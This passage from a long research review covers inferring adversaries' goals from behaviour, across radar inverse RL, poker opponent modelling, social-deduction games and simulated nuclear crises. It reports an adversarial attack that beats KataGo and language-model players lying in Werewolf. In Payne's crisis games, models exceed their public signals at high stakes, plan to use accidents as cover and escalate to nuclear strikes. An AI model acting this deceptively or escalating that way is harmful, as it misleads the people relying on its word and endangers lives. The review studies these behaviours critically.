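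As long as the radar's responses don't contradict each other, its true utility still satisfies Afriat's conditions, so an observer who keeps the whole feasible set has not ruled it out. Masking mainly works against observers who pick one estimate from the middle of the set. An observer who expected masking could pay more attention to utilities near the edge, and would not treat a failed test as proof that the radar was simple. The radar could anticipate this too, which leads back to the bluffing games described earlier.

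### A pursuing radar, a battle game and six intrusions

Three projects already mentioned tried to recover the objectives of particular opponents. They differ in how much the researchers knew about the right answer.

| Study | Who or what produced the behaviour | What the researchers knew about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanem and colleagues (2025) | A planning program in the radar task, trained agents in the others | The exact reward function |
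| Rucker and colleagues (2021) | Computer-controlled soldiers in a combat game | The strategy each side had orders to follow |
| Shinde and Doshi (2025) | Human teams attacking computers in an exercise | Only what the record of the attack suggested |

Ghanem and colleagues' method is meant for real-time use, so it revises its estimate after each observation, whereas many deep-learning methods for IRL wait for a whole batch of behaviour. A small neural network represents the current estimate of the adversary's costs, and a planner computes what the adversary would do if that estimate were right. The program compares this with what the adversary actually did, then adjusts the network to give the real behaviour a lower cost and the planner's version a higher one. It also tracks how sharply the costs curve and uses this to set the size of each adjustment.

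In Ghanem and colleagues' radar experiment, a mobile radar chases a moving target, and its reward measures how much its signals reveal about the target's position. The target tries to learn this reward from the chase. To test the learned reward, they gave it to a simulated radar and counted how much of the true reward that radar collected. Their method scored 925 on average, compared with 423 for the best of three established methods. The average covers every training episode, so it reflects both how quickly and how accurately a method learns.

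Other experiments used standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which a trained agent supplied a single recorded run. The method was given the agent's movements but not its control inputs, which is realistic for an outside observer. On a scale where the trained agent's own reward is 1, the method averaged 0.68 on a task of driving a car up a hill, against 0.25 for the next best method. On a task with a hopping robot, the scores were 0.803 and 0.799, a difference well within the variation between runs.

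The radar result is encouraging about speed, but the setup made the target's inference much easier. The target and the radar used the same kind of planner, and both looked ten steps ahead and compared 25 possible paths. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the target already knew the planner and had to find only the reward. The network's only input was the radar's position relative to the target, and the true reward depended on nothing else. The target never used what it learned to get away, so the radar would have gained nothing by hiding its goal.

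The method processes observations one at a time, but it runs in real time only if the computer finishes each update before the next observation arrives. In the standard tasks, episodes of 150 to 200 steps took between 30 seconds and two minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The table of curvatures also grows with the square of the number of adjustable values in the network. The radar network had about 640 values, so its table had roughly 410,000 entries. A network with a million values would need a trillion entries, although Ghanem and colleagues point to approximations that would reduce this.

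Rucker and colleagues' infantry battles are an earlier example in which the researchers knew the strategy but not the reward. The game's software controlled every soldier, and the researchers nudged each side towards a strategy. The classifier described earlier identified the strategy correctly 72 per cent of the time from the recovered rewards and 61 per cent of the time from the summary of behaviour. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right 36 per cent of the time, so both the rewards and the summary contained information about the strategy.

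A program that was not given the strategies grouped the battles by their recovered rewards. It put 9 of the 11 retreats in one group and 20 of the 25 assaults and flanking attacks in another, but it could not separate assaults from flanking attacks. A defender would want to tell these apart because they require troops in different places.

To recover the rewards, Rucker and colleagues replayed each battle and moved one soldier around while all the others followed their recorded paths, so enemies never reacted to what that soldier did. The researchers also tried several ways of summarising the behaviour and chose the one whose rewards looked best to a person. This was reasonable for getting an early method working, but someone facing an unknown opponent would not know what good rewards should look like.

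Shinde and Doshi studied human intruders. The US defence research agency DARPA had hired teams to attack computers in an exercise and published the system logs, from which Shinde and Doshi took six attacks. For each attack, their program started from a known sign of the intrusion, such as a malicious file, traced it back to its origin, and then traced forward to everything it had affected. The program matched the resulting events to a public catalogue of attack techniques, which turned each attack into a short list of actions such as gaining access, downloading a tool or deleting evidence. It reduced the largest attack record, which contained 469,094 links between programs, files and network connections, to 17 actions. The six lists ranged from seven to 55 actions.

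The program then estimated the weights an attacker gave to six features: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. Nobody had recorded what the teams wanted, so Shinde and Doshi compared two IRL methods. In four attacks, the two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.94, meaning they differed only in the order of two adjacent features. The lowest correlation was 0.77. Both methods could be wrong even when they agreed, because they used the same actions and features.

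Shinde and Doshi also compared the rankings with what they call the ground truth, a list of features that they drew up from the story of each attack. The two matched well, but both were based on the same actions. If an attacker deletes files, for example, evasion goes on the list and the program gives it a high weight. In one attack, the list left out evasion even though the attacker had deleted a malicious file. The program still ranked evasion highly, and may well have been closer to the truth than the list.

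The features also make it easy to confuse an attacker's means with its ends. The program counts downloading tools as discoverability and contacting an outside server as attributability, and most intruders have to do both to get anything done. Both features came out among the strongest preferences in all six attacks. Taken literally, this means every intruder wanted the defenders to find and identify them, but a better reading is that the attackers accepted these risks for the sake of something else, which the six features may not include.

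A defender who took the inferred weights at face value could also mistake an attacker's inability for a preference. One attacker never gained higher privileges or erased its tools, and the program inferred that it placed a negative value on impact and evasion. Another tried to insert code into running programs, failed, and used a different method, and the program inferred that it placed little value on sophistication. Shinde and Doshi's model does allow for failed attempts to gain privileges, but the computers in the exercise also crashed occasionally during attacks of this kind.

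Shinde and Doshi hope that such preferences will help identify attackers, because habits change more slowly than tools. This is plausible, but the six attacks do not test it. Two pairs of attacks had the same features in their top group, so the broad rankings would not always distinguish attackers. Identifying attackers would also require evidence that one team produces similar weights in different attacks. The results also do not show whether the method would work on AI intruders such as those of July 2026, which may not have human habits.

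### Who chooses the features

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the adversary could care about. Rucker and colleagues described each soldier's position using distances and angles to friends and enemies, so their method could not have found that a side wanted to hold a particular hill. Similarly, none of Shinde and Doshi's six features would describe the goal of an intruder who only wanted to measure how fast the defenders responded. The program would still return weights, probably with a high one for discoverability, and the analyst might never suspect that the real objective was missing.

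A neural network can combine its inputs in ways that nobody planned, but somebody still has to choose them. Afriat's test doesn't need a list of possible objectives, but the observer must know the radar's budget and prices, and even specialists can disagree about those. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assumed that a radar has more reason to watch a target whose position it expects to know poorly, because their model gives such a target a low price. Pattanayak and colleagues assumed the opposite in their model of beam allocation. Either assumption works in a simulation, because the researchers also program the radar. An observer facing a real radar would have to find out which assumption was right, or could draw the wrong conclusion from perfectly accurate measurements.

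The obvious remedy is to test these methods on real adversaries with known objectives, but such data are rare. Navies and intruders seldom publish their objectives, and a published account may be wrong or dishonest. An exercise could supply the data if the organisers gave each attacking team a secret objective and asked analysts to recover it from the logs alone. The DARPA exercise came close, since its attackers were people who could have been asked about their objectives.

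## Game-playing programs: predicting opponents and finding hidden goals

In games such as Avalon and Werewolf, players secretly belong to a side and reveal it at the end, so researchers can check whether a program guessed the sides correctly. Poker, chess and Go have no secret objectives, because everyone is trying to win. Poker researchers have instead studied how well a program can predict an opponent's moves, and whether acting on those predictions improves its results.

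### Four ways to model an opponent

Albrecht and Stone sort the methods for modelling other agents into families, one of which is policy reconstruction, where the observer estimates the opponent's policy from its moves. Fictitious play does this by counting how often the opponent makes each move, which misses any habit that depends on the situation. Later programs therefore keep a separate count for each recent history, but the number of counts grows quickly with the length of the history. If a patrol boat's behaviour depends on its last ten radar readings, and each reading can take four values, the observer needs about a million counts (4¹⁰), and most will stay at zero.

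Type-based reasoning can be faster. The program starts with a list of possible opponents, called types, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move. A few moves may be enough to identify the opponent's type if it is on the list, but if it isn't, the program can assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong type. Suppose the list for the patrol boat contains a cautious type, which turns back at the line on 90 per cent of trips, and an undecided type, which turns back on half of them. If the program starts with equal probabilities and the real boat turns back on one of ten trips, the program will assign the undecided type a probability of more than 99.999 per cent, even though a boat of that type would turn back once or not at all in ten trips only about 1 per cent of the time.

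Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another, so Albrecht and Stone also describe programs that test whether the favoured type is plausible in its own right. These programs can switch to a cautious strategy if the type keeps failing the test.

Plan recognition looks for the goal behind a series of actions. One method, by Ramírez and Geffner, compares the most efficient way of reaching each possible goal with the most efficient way that includes the actions so far. Suppose a boat may be bound for a fishing ground 10 miles from port or for a cable 12 miles away, and it passes a buoy on the direct route to the cable. Going past the buoy makes the trip to the fishing ground 15 miles long, 5 more than necessary, but adds nothing to the trip to the cable, so the cable is the more likely goal. However, most plan-recognition methods assume that the agent does not know anyone is watching.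 An operator who did know could send a boat bound for the fishing ground past the buoy to mislead the observer.

Recursive reasoning allows for an opponent that is also modelling the program. The program works out what the opponent will do, given what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on down to a fixed depth, where it assumes something simple such as random play. According to Albrecht and Stone, one large study of human play found that people reason one or two levels deep on average, and in some experiments between programs, going deeper than two levels added little. The method assumes that the opponent is rational and reasons less deeply than the program does, so if both sides use it, the assumption about depth must be false for at least one of them.

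### Exploiting a habit, and being exploited

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays Rock. A player who notices that habit can switch to Paper and win every round.

However, the opponent may be repeating Rock to lure the first player into switching to Paper. While the first player was choosing at random, the opponent could play Rock every time without lowering its average score. Once the first player has switched to Paper, the opponent can win every round with Scissors until the first player notices.

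Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p*, and otherwise plays freely and does as much damage as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player then picks the strategy σ that maximises

*p* *u*(σ, model) + (1 − *p*) min_τ *u*(σ, τ)

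Here *u* is the player's average winnings, and τ stands for any strategy the opponent could use. When *p* is 0 the answer is an equilibrium strategy, and when *p* is 1 it is the best response to the model. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and a model that predicts Rock every time, the answers are:

| Confidence in the model (*p*) | Restricted Nash response | Average win if the model is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
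|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, Rock one third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always Paper | 1 | 1 |

With middling confidence, the player gets two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the possible loss.

Johanson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. The results for A60, a weak program, are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

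| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against any other program | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to it | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response beat A60 by an enormous margin and lost to every other opponent. Small differences between opponents also mattered. Two of the seven programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one won about 30 per cent less against the other than a response built for that opponent. For the restricted responses, the drop was about 5 per cent. A navy that had modelled a rival's boat closely would face the same problem if the rival made a minor software update.

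The player still has to choose *p* by judging how far to trust the model. The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) treats a habit as real only when the opponent's moves differ clearly from equilibrium play. It computes a restricted response, then searches the whole game for the worst average loss that any opponent could inflict on that strategy. If the loss exceeds a preset limit, the program discards the strategy and tries a lower *p*. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it cannot push the expected loss over the limit.

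In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, setting *p* to 0.5 against one flawed opponent achieved 46 per cent of the best response's gain while being 6 per cent as exploitable. The program also stayed within its budget through 36,000 hands of hostile testing in three small games. But the check requires a complete map of the game, and in a larger version of Leduc, short matches gave the program too little evidence to confirm many of its opponents' habits.

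*AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a program that learned to exploit weak players in small poker games while nearly breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. The near-even result is a sign of sound general play, but it does not show that the program is hard to exploit, because even a player who always chooses Rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against the equilibrium strategy.

### Winning without a model

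The poker programs that beat top professionals relied very little on opponent modelling. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, which defeated four specialists over 120,000 hands of two-player hold'em. Libratus approximated an equilibrium by playing against itself, then computed finer strategies for situations that came up in play. It used its opponents' bets mainly to find gaps in its own strategy. When the professionals chose bet sizes that the original computation had left out, a self-improvement module computed responses.

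Its successor, Pluribus, plays six-player poker with a fixed strategy that does not adapt to how particular opponents have played. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could study the habits of the program and of one another. Pluribus still won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

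When Pluribus looks ahead, it considers four ways each player might continue, such as folding more often or raising more often. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with every hand it could have, and balances those choices so that its bets reveal little about its cards.

Brown and Sandholm argue against exploiting opponents because a program that departs from equilibrium usually exposes itself to exploitation, and because outside small games the known methods for exploiting opponents need too many hands of play to compete with people. Six years later, Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still called the effectiveness of opponent modelling in such games "quite limited". DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, also aimed at equilibrium through self-play.

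A navy cannot simply copy this approach, because computing an equilibrium requires both sides' payoffs. The rules of poker specify them, but a navy has to infer the other side's payoffs from its behaviour, which is generally consistent with many possible payoffs.

The guarantee against losing on average also holds only for two players with exactly opposed interests. Two pilots whose boats meet head-on, for example, both want to avoid a collision. Both turning right is an equilibrium, and so is both turning left. If each pilot computes an equilibrium separately and they settle on different ones, the boats collide. Brown and Sandholm make the same point with a game in which players try to spread out around a ring. The players can space themselves evenly in infinitely many ways, so if each computes an equilibrium alone, they will probably end up badly spaced.

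### A strong player in an unfamiliar position

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to see coming. It worked even when KataGo searched through ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Anyone who had studied KataGo's record would have expected it to beat every amateur.

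KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program and found a new ring attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. After further training, another variation won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply. The extra training seems to have made the attacks harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness.

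KataGo's objective was known, and so was its skill in ordinary positions. The forecast failed because the attack produced positions unlike those on which KataGo's record was based. An analyst who saw only the lost games and assumed near-optimal play, as many IRL methods do, would conclude that KataGo's objective gave little weight to keeping its stones. Similarly, a patrol boat that has made a thousand uneventful trips could do something senseless in an unusual pattern of traffic, and the neighbour might look for a motive behind it.

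### Hidden plans

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century, negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. They all want to control as much of the map as possible, but they can lie about whom they will attack next. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation. It assumed that people would pursue their own interests while staying fairly close to the way people usually play. A program that had learned only from playing itself might have settled on conventions that no human shared.

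Cicero played 40 anonymous online games and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had taken part in more than one game. It therefore dealt successfully with talk, alliances and possible betrayal. But it only had to infer each player's plan for the coming turns, because the rules fixed the objective.

### Hidden sides

Avalon comes closer to the neighbour's problem, because some players want the others to fail. In a simple version, two of five players are secretly Evil. Small teams go on quests, and any Evil member can make their team's quest fail. The Good players have to work out whom to keep off the teams.

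*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) divides this work between a language model, which reads the conversation, and a probabilistic model, which keeps track of the possible roles. For example, a Good player looking for the two Evil players among Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan starts with six possible pairs. If Ann and Ben go on a quest and it fails, at least one of them is Evil, so the pair cannot be Cara and Dan. If Ann and Cara then fail as well, the pair cannot be Ben and Dan. Ann is in three of the four remaining pairs. A successful quest would not rule out any pair, because an Evil player may let a quest succeed to avoid suspicion.

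This kind of logic is seldom enough on its own to identify the Evil players. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 250 games of this simple version, and the quest results identified the Evil pair in only 12. The remaining evidence had to come mostly from what the players said.

They then asked language models to name the Evil pair in 25 of the games. Claude Opus 5.5 got both names right in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Guessing would get both right in about four. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 12 games to 18 after training on the other 225 games.

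With so few games, the gap between 18 and 16 could easily be luck. Language models also wrote all the dialogue, following assigned tactics such as half-truths and reverse accusations, so the trained detectors may have learned how those models write deception. Saad and colleagues also tried the detectors on 20 games between people, with five suspects instead of four. The trained versions named the right pair in 20 to 47 per cent of games, and the untrained model in 20 or 40 per cent, depending on the prompt. Training improved the round-by-round guesses but did not reliably improve the final verdict.

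People find such inferences hard too. In the full version of Avalon, a Good player called Merlin knows who is Evil and has to help the other Good players without making that knowledge obvious. If the Good side wins its quests, the Evil side gets one chance to name Merlin. Among the experienced players in *InMind* (2025), the Evil side named Merlin correctly in 41 per cent of the 22 games that reached this stage. Guessing at random among the four Good players would be right 25 per cent of the time, and would do at least as well as these players in about one in 14 sets of 22 games. As with the masking radar, the more useful Merlin's actions are, the more they reveal.

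### From a hidden side to a particular lie

Detecting individual lies is a different task from identifying hostile players. In *WOLF* (2025), language models played 100 games of Werewolf, in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The werewolves lied in 31 per cent of their turns. When other players called a statement a lie, they were right about 72 per cent of the time, but they caught only about 48 per cent of the lies. Lies of omission lasted longer than outright inventions.

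As with the patrol boat's alarm, a larger share of the accusations would be wrong if lies were rarer. Suppose one statement in ten in such a game is a lie. If instead one in a hundred were a lie and the models behaved the same way, only about one accusation in five would be correct.

A detector is more useful if its confidence shows which accusations to trust. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), when a DeepSeek model acting as an observer was at least 95 per cent confident, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. A Llama model never expressed that much confidence. The players' rate of lying depended on their role and did not rise as a game went on, so an observer could not have identified a wolf by watching for an increase in lying.

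Nobody has yet established what identifies the liars. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studied 12-player games in Chinese. Five judges could distinguish the two sides better than chance, and telling a model that it was a wolf changed its language even when the public situation stayed the same. But a wolf may talk differently because it is trying to persuade people of something different. In one game, a wolf dismissed two matching reports as "too much of a coincidence". An emotion dictionary counted the word "too", which doesn't show that the speaker was agitated or that the accusation was false.

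In all these games, the players know which objectives are possible. They can be confident that an Evil player wants quests to fail, and in the simple version of Avalon they know that there are exactly two Evil players. A navy has no complete list of an opponent's possible objectives, and adding one more can change what the evidence means. *Triadic Werewolf* includes a Jester, who wins by getting voted out and so has a reason to look guilty. Villagers who did not know about the Jester would probably mistake it for a clumsy wolf and become more certain with each suspicious remark. A navy could make the same mistake with a boat whose operator wanted it to draw fire.

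## Language models reading each other in simulated crises

Unlike players of Avalon, leaders in an international crisis often do not know what the other side wants. Researchers have begun putting language models in that position. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented nations. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

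Those studies mainly concerned what the models did. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation that also recorded what each model expected its opponent to do, so these forecasts can be compared with what the opponent did.

### Forecast, signal and action

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling about 330 turns. Most games matched two different models, and each model also played itself once.

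On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then wrote a public signal of what it intended and chose an action. The action did not have to match the signal. Each side chose its action before seeing the other's.

The models chose from 30 options described in words. Each option also had a number, which the models never saw, running from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. Some of the options were:

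| Points | Option |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 20 | Limited sanctions |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Nuclear test as a demonstration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
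| 725 | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The study is not entirely clear about when opponents saw the signals. One passage describes them as a means of communication within the turn, but in the detailed description of the procedure they arrive on the next turn, together with the action. In that case, a false signal could change what an opponent expected later but could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied.

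### How good the forecasts were

Errors are in points on the scale above. The bias column gives the average direction of the error, and the fourth column covers only the forecasts that were too low.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Average miss when too low | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | 6 too high | 172 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 135 | 11% |
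| Gemini | 149 | 55 too high | 179 | 8% |

The study's main text presents the average errors as results from games without a deadline, but an appendix gives the same numbers for all 21 games, so it is hard to tell how much worse the forecasts became under deadlines.

GPT-5.2 tended to predict less aggression than its opponents showed, while Gemini tended to predict more. When any of the three models underestimated an opponent's aggression, it was off by a lot. These errors would matter most to a defender, because they leave the defender unprepared.

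The scale makes the averages hard to interpret. Limited sanctions and all-out conventional war are 80 points apart, less than Claude's average error. In the range between one and several tactical nuclear strikes, by contrast, a forecast that is one step off can miss by 150 points. The study also counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a model that predicted a diplomatic protest would be counted as exactly right if the opponent sent troops across the border. By this generous standard, Claude's forecasts were exact 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. A useful benchmark would be a rule that always predicts the opponent will repeat its last move.

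The models also wrote descriptions of their opponents. The study presents these as having emerged from play, but some closely follow the briefings. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The intelligence briefing on that side's fictional leader used nearly the same words. The description was accurate, but GPT-5.2 may have been repeating the briefing. The forecasts are better evidence of inference, because no briefing contained the opponent's next move.

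### Reading the signals

Claude's actions stayed within 50 points of its signals on 72 per cent of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75 per cent and Gemini's on 50 per cent. When Claude departed from its signals, it usually did more than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 usually did less.

Claude's honesty also varied with the level of the crisis. Its signals and actions matched 84 per cent of the time below 200 points. It exceeded its signal 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500 points, and 60 per cent of the time above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Claude sometimes gave this kind of reason itself, writing on one turn that its dramatic escalation exploited the opponent's expectation of restraint.

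The pattern is probably less sharp than it looks from these percentages. A tolerance of 50 points covers several options at the bottom of the scale. Higher up, neighbouring options are usually at least 100 points apart, so the same tolerance rarely covers even one step. The study also appears to sort turns by the action taken rather than the signal. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened the opponent's cities (850). Sorted by action, this is a high-level turn on which Claude exceeded its signal, so it does not lower the 84 per cent match rate for low levels. These figures do not measure how often mild signals are followed by severe actions, which an opponent would need to know.

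Threats are another kind of signal. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, and other models described them as hollow. Yet opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. Either GPT-5.2's reputation for not following through had little immediate effect on opponents' behaviour, or they de-escalated for reasons unrelated to the threats.

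### When a deadline changed the opponent

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the game ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the model that held more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models, but won six of its eight deadline games. Its median peak level of escalation was 175 points in the open-ended games and 900 in the deadline games.

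GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict this. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals perfectly for five turns and predicted another conventional assault (80). GPT-5.2 instead used a tactical nuclear weapon (450). In a standoff limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and predicted a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won.

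Five turns are weak evidence even if conditions stay the same. By the calculation used earlier for approaches without a shot, five consistent turns are compatible with a 45 per cent chance of a break on the next one. None of the five was the last turn before a deadline, so they were also poor evidence about what GPT-5.2 would do when it had no later turn in which to recover, just as thirty slow approaches are poor evidence about a fast one.

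The models sometimes noticed the danger but gave it too little weight and got the forecast wrong. Before the standoff ended, Claude wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but then predicted only a threat.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The thief in the earlier game, who hides a preference until the last night, would behave this way. But in the reasoning quoted from those turns, GPT-5.2 discusses the territory it is about to lose and doesn't mention having made anyone feel safe. A model that responded to each turn separately, with no plan to deceive, could have behaved and reasoned the same way.

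The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one story, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, that defeat meant the end of the regime. The study acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### Accidents only one side knows about

The simulation also tested how models handle unintended escalation. Whenever a model chose an option at 125 points or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The program notified the model of the replacement, but the opponent saw only the more severe action. These accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

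No model told its opponent that a move had been an accident, although the instructions invited the models to consider it. Some planned to take advantage of the confusion. Claude noted that its opponent might read an accident as part of a calculated strategy, which would provide cover for a deliberate move. When an opponent had an accident, models treated it as evidence of the opponent's character. Payne compares this with the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their personality instead of their circumstances.

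Assuming intent was often reasonable, though. Suppose 10 per cent of an opponent's nuclear-level moves are accidents, and it deliberately exceeds its signals on 65 per cent of the rest, roughly as Claude did. When that opponent exceeds its signals, the chance that the move was an accident is only about 15 per cent. If it deliberately exceeds them on only 10 per cent of the rest, closer to GPT-5.2's overall rate, the chance is 53 per cent. The same jump should therefore lead to different conclusions about different opponents. A model that had just had an accident itself also had good reason to consider that its opponent might have had one.

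The study contradicts itself about its most dramatic misprediction. On turn 19 of a game about regime survival, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fight an all-out conventional war (100). The game then recorded a strategic nuclear attack by GPT-5.2 (1000). Some footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose this attack, but the main text says that it chose several tactical strikes (725) and that an accident escalated them to a strategic attack.

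The main text is probably right. The option at 1000 is exactly three above the one at 725, and three is the most an accident could add. GPT-5.2's written explanation also described strikes limited to military targets in the disputed territory, which fits the option at 725 but not an attack on population centres. Payne also says in the essay that strategic attacks happened "a couple of times by accident" and once by choice. A log of GPT-5.2's selection before the accident would settle the question.

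If 725 is correct, Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2's choice by 625 points, which is still a serious error, and chance added the other 275. But anyone who inferred GPT-5.2's objective from the final outcome would conclude that it was willing to destroy cities, when it had chosen a less severe action.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the study's totals. It points out that the totals count accidents as if the models had chosen them, and that accidents could only make a move more severe. The study also contrasts GPT-5.2, which reached 1000 twice, with Claude, which never went above 850. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, and Claude may just have been luckier. If Claude chose 850 ten times, with a 10 per cent chance each time of an accident that raised the move by one, two or three steps with equal probability,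 it had about an even chance of reaching 1000 at least once.

### What made the models escalate

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but nuclear moves could still have been a minority. An average game contained about 31 moves across both sides, so if each move had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a tactical strike or worse, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. Still, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

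The models may have been disposed to escalate, but the rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe option gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. Threatening cities was worth no more than threatening military forces until someone had used a nuclear weapon. A model whose only objective was to win would have had good reason to escalate under these rules, so its moves would look much like those of a model disposed to escalate.

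In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, varied the game while keeping the model the same. They gave two AI players a long-running border dispute but no set goals, and let them write their own moves. The crisis included nuclear demonstrations but no war. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

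League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than the model's disposition. They say they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their players also wrote free-form moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and a menu that lists nuclear strikes might make those strikes more likely. They propose a few hundred runs with the same model and scenario, varying separately whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu.

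In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that the models' behaviour may come from their training text. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also tend to publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials usually express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders decide. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it.

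An experiment on newer models suggests that the objective cannot be the whole explanation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a ten-round contest. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and according to the prompt, its leaders expected to win. In one version it was already so far ahead that it would win without a strike. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 runs of that version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. All the models had the same instructions and options, so the differences must have come from the models or their settings.

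Touchent's results also give some support to the explanation from training text. When the prompt was in Japanese, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in that version fell from 40 per cent to zero. In a follow-up with an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with suffering. But the language made no clear difference to five of the nine models, most of which launched almost every time.

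These studies suggest that the stated goal gives a model a reason to escalate, and that the model's training affects how far it will go. An outsider who sees only the escalation cannot easily separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the training. Observing the same model under different goals helps.

In some cases the model may not be responding to the situation at all. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An opponent that knew the history would have predicted the invasion, but studying the state of the board would not have helped it work out France's objective.

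### Studying a copy of the opponent

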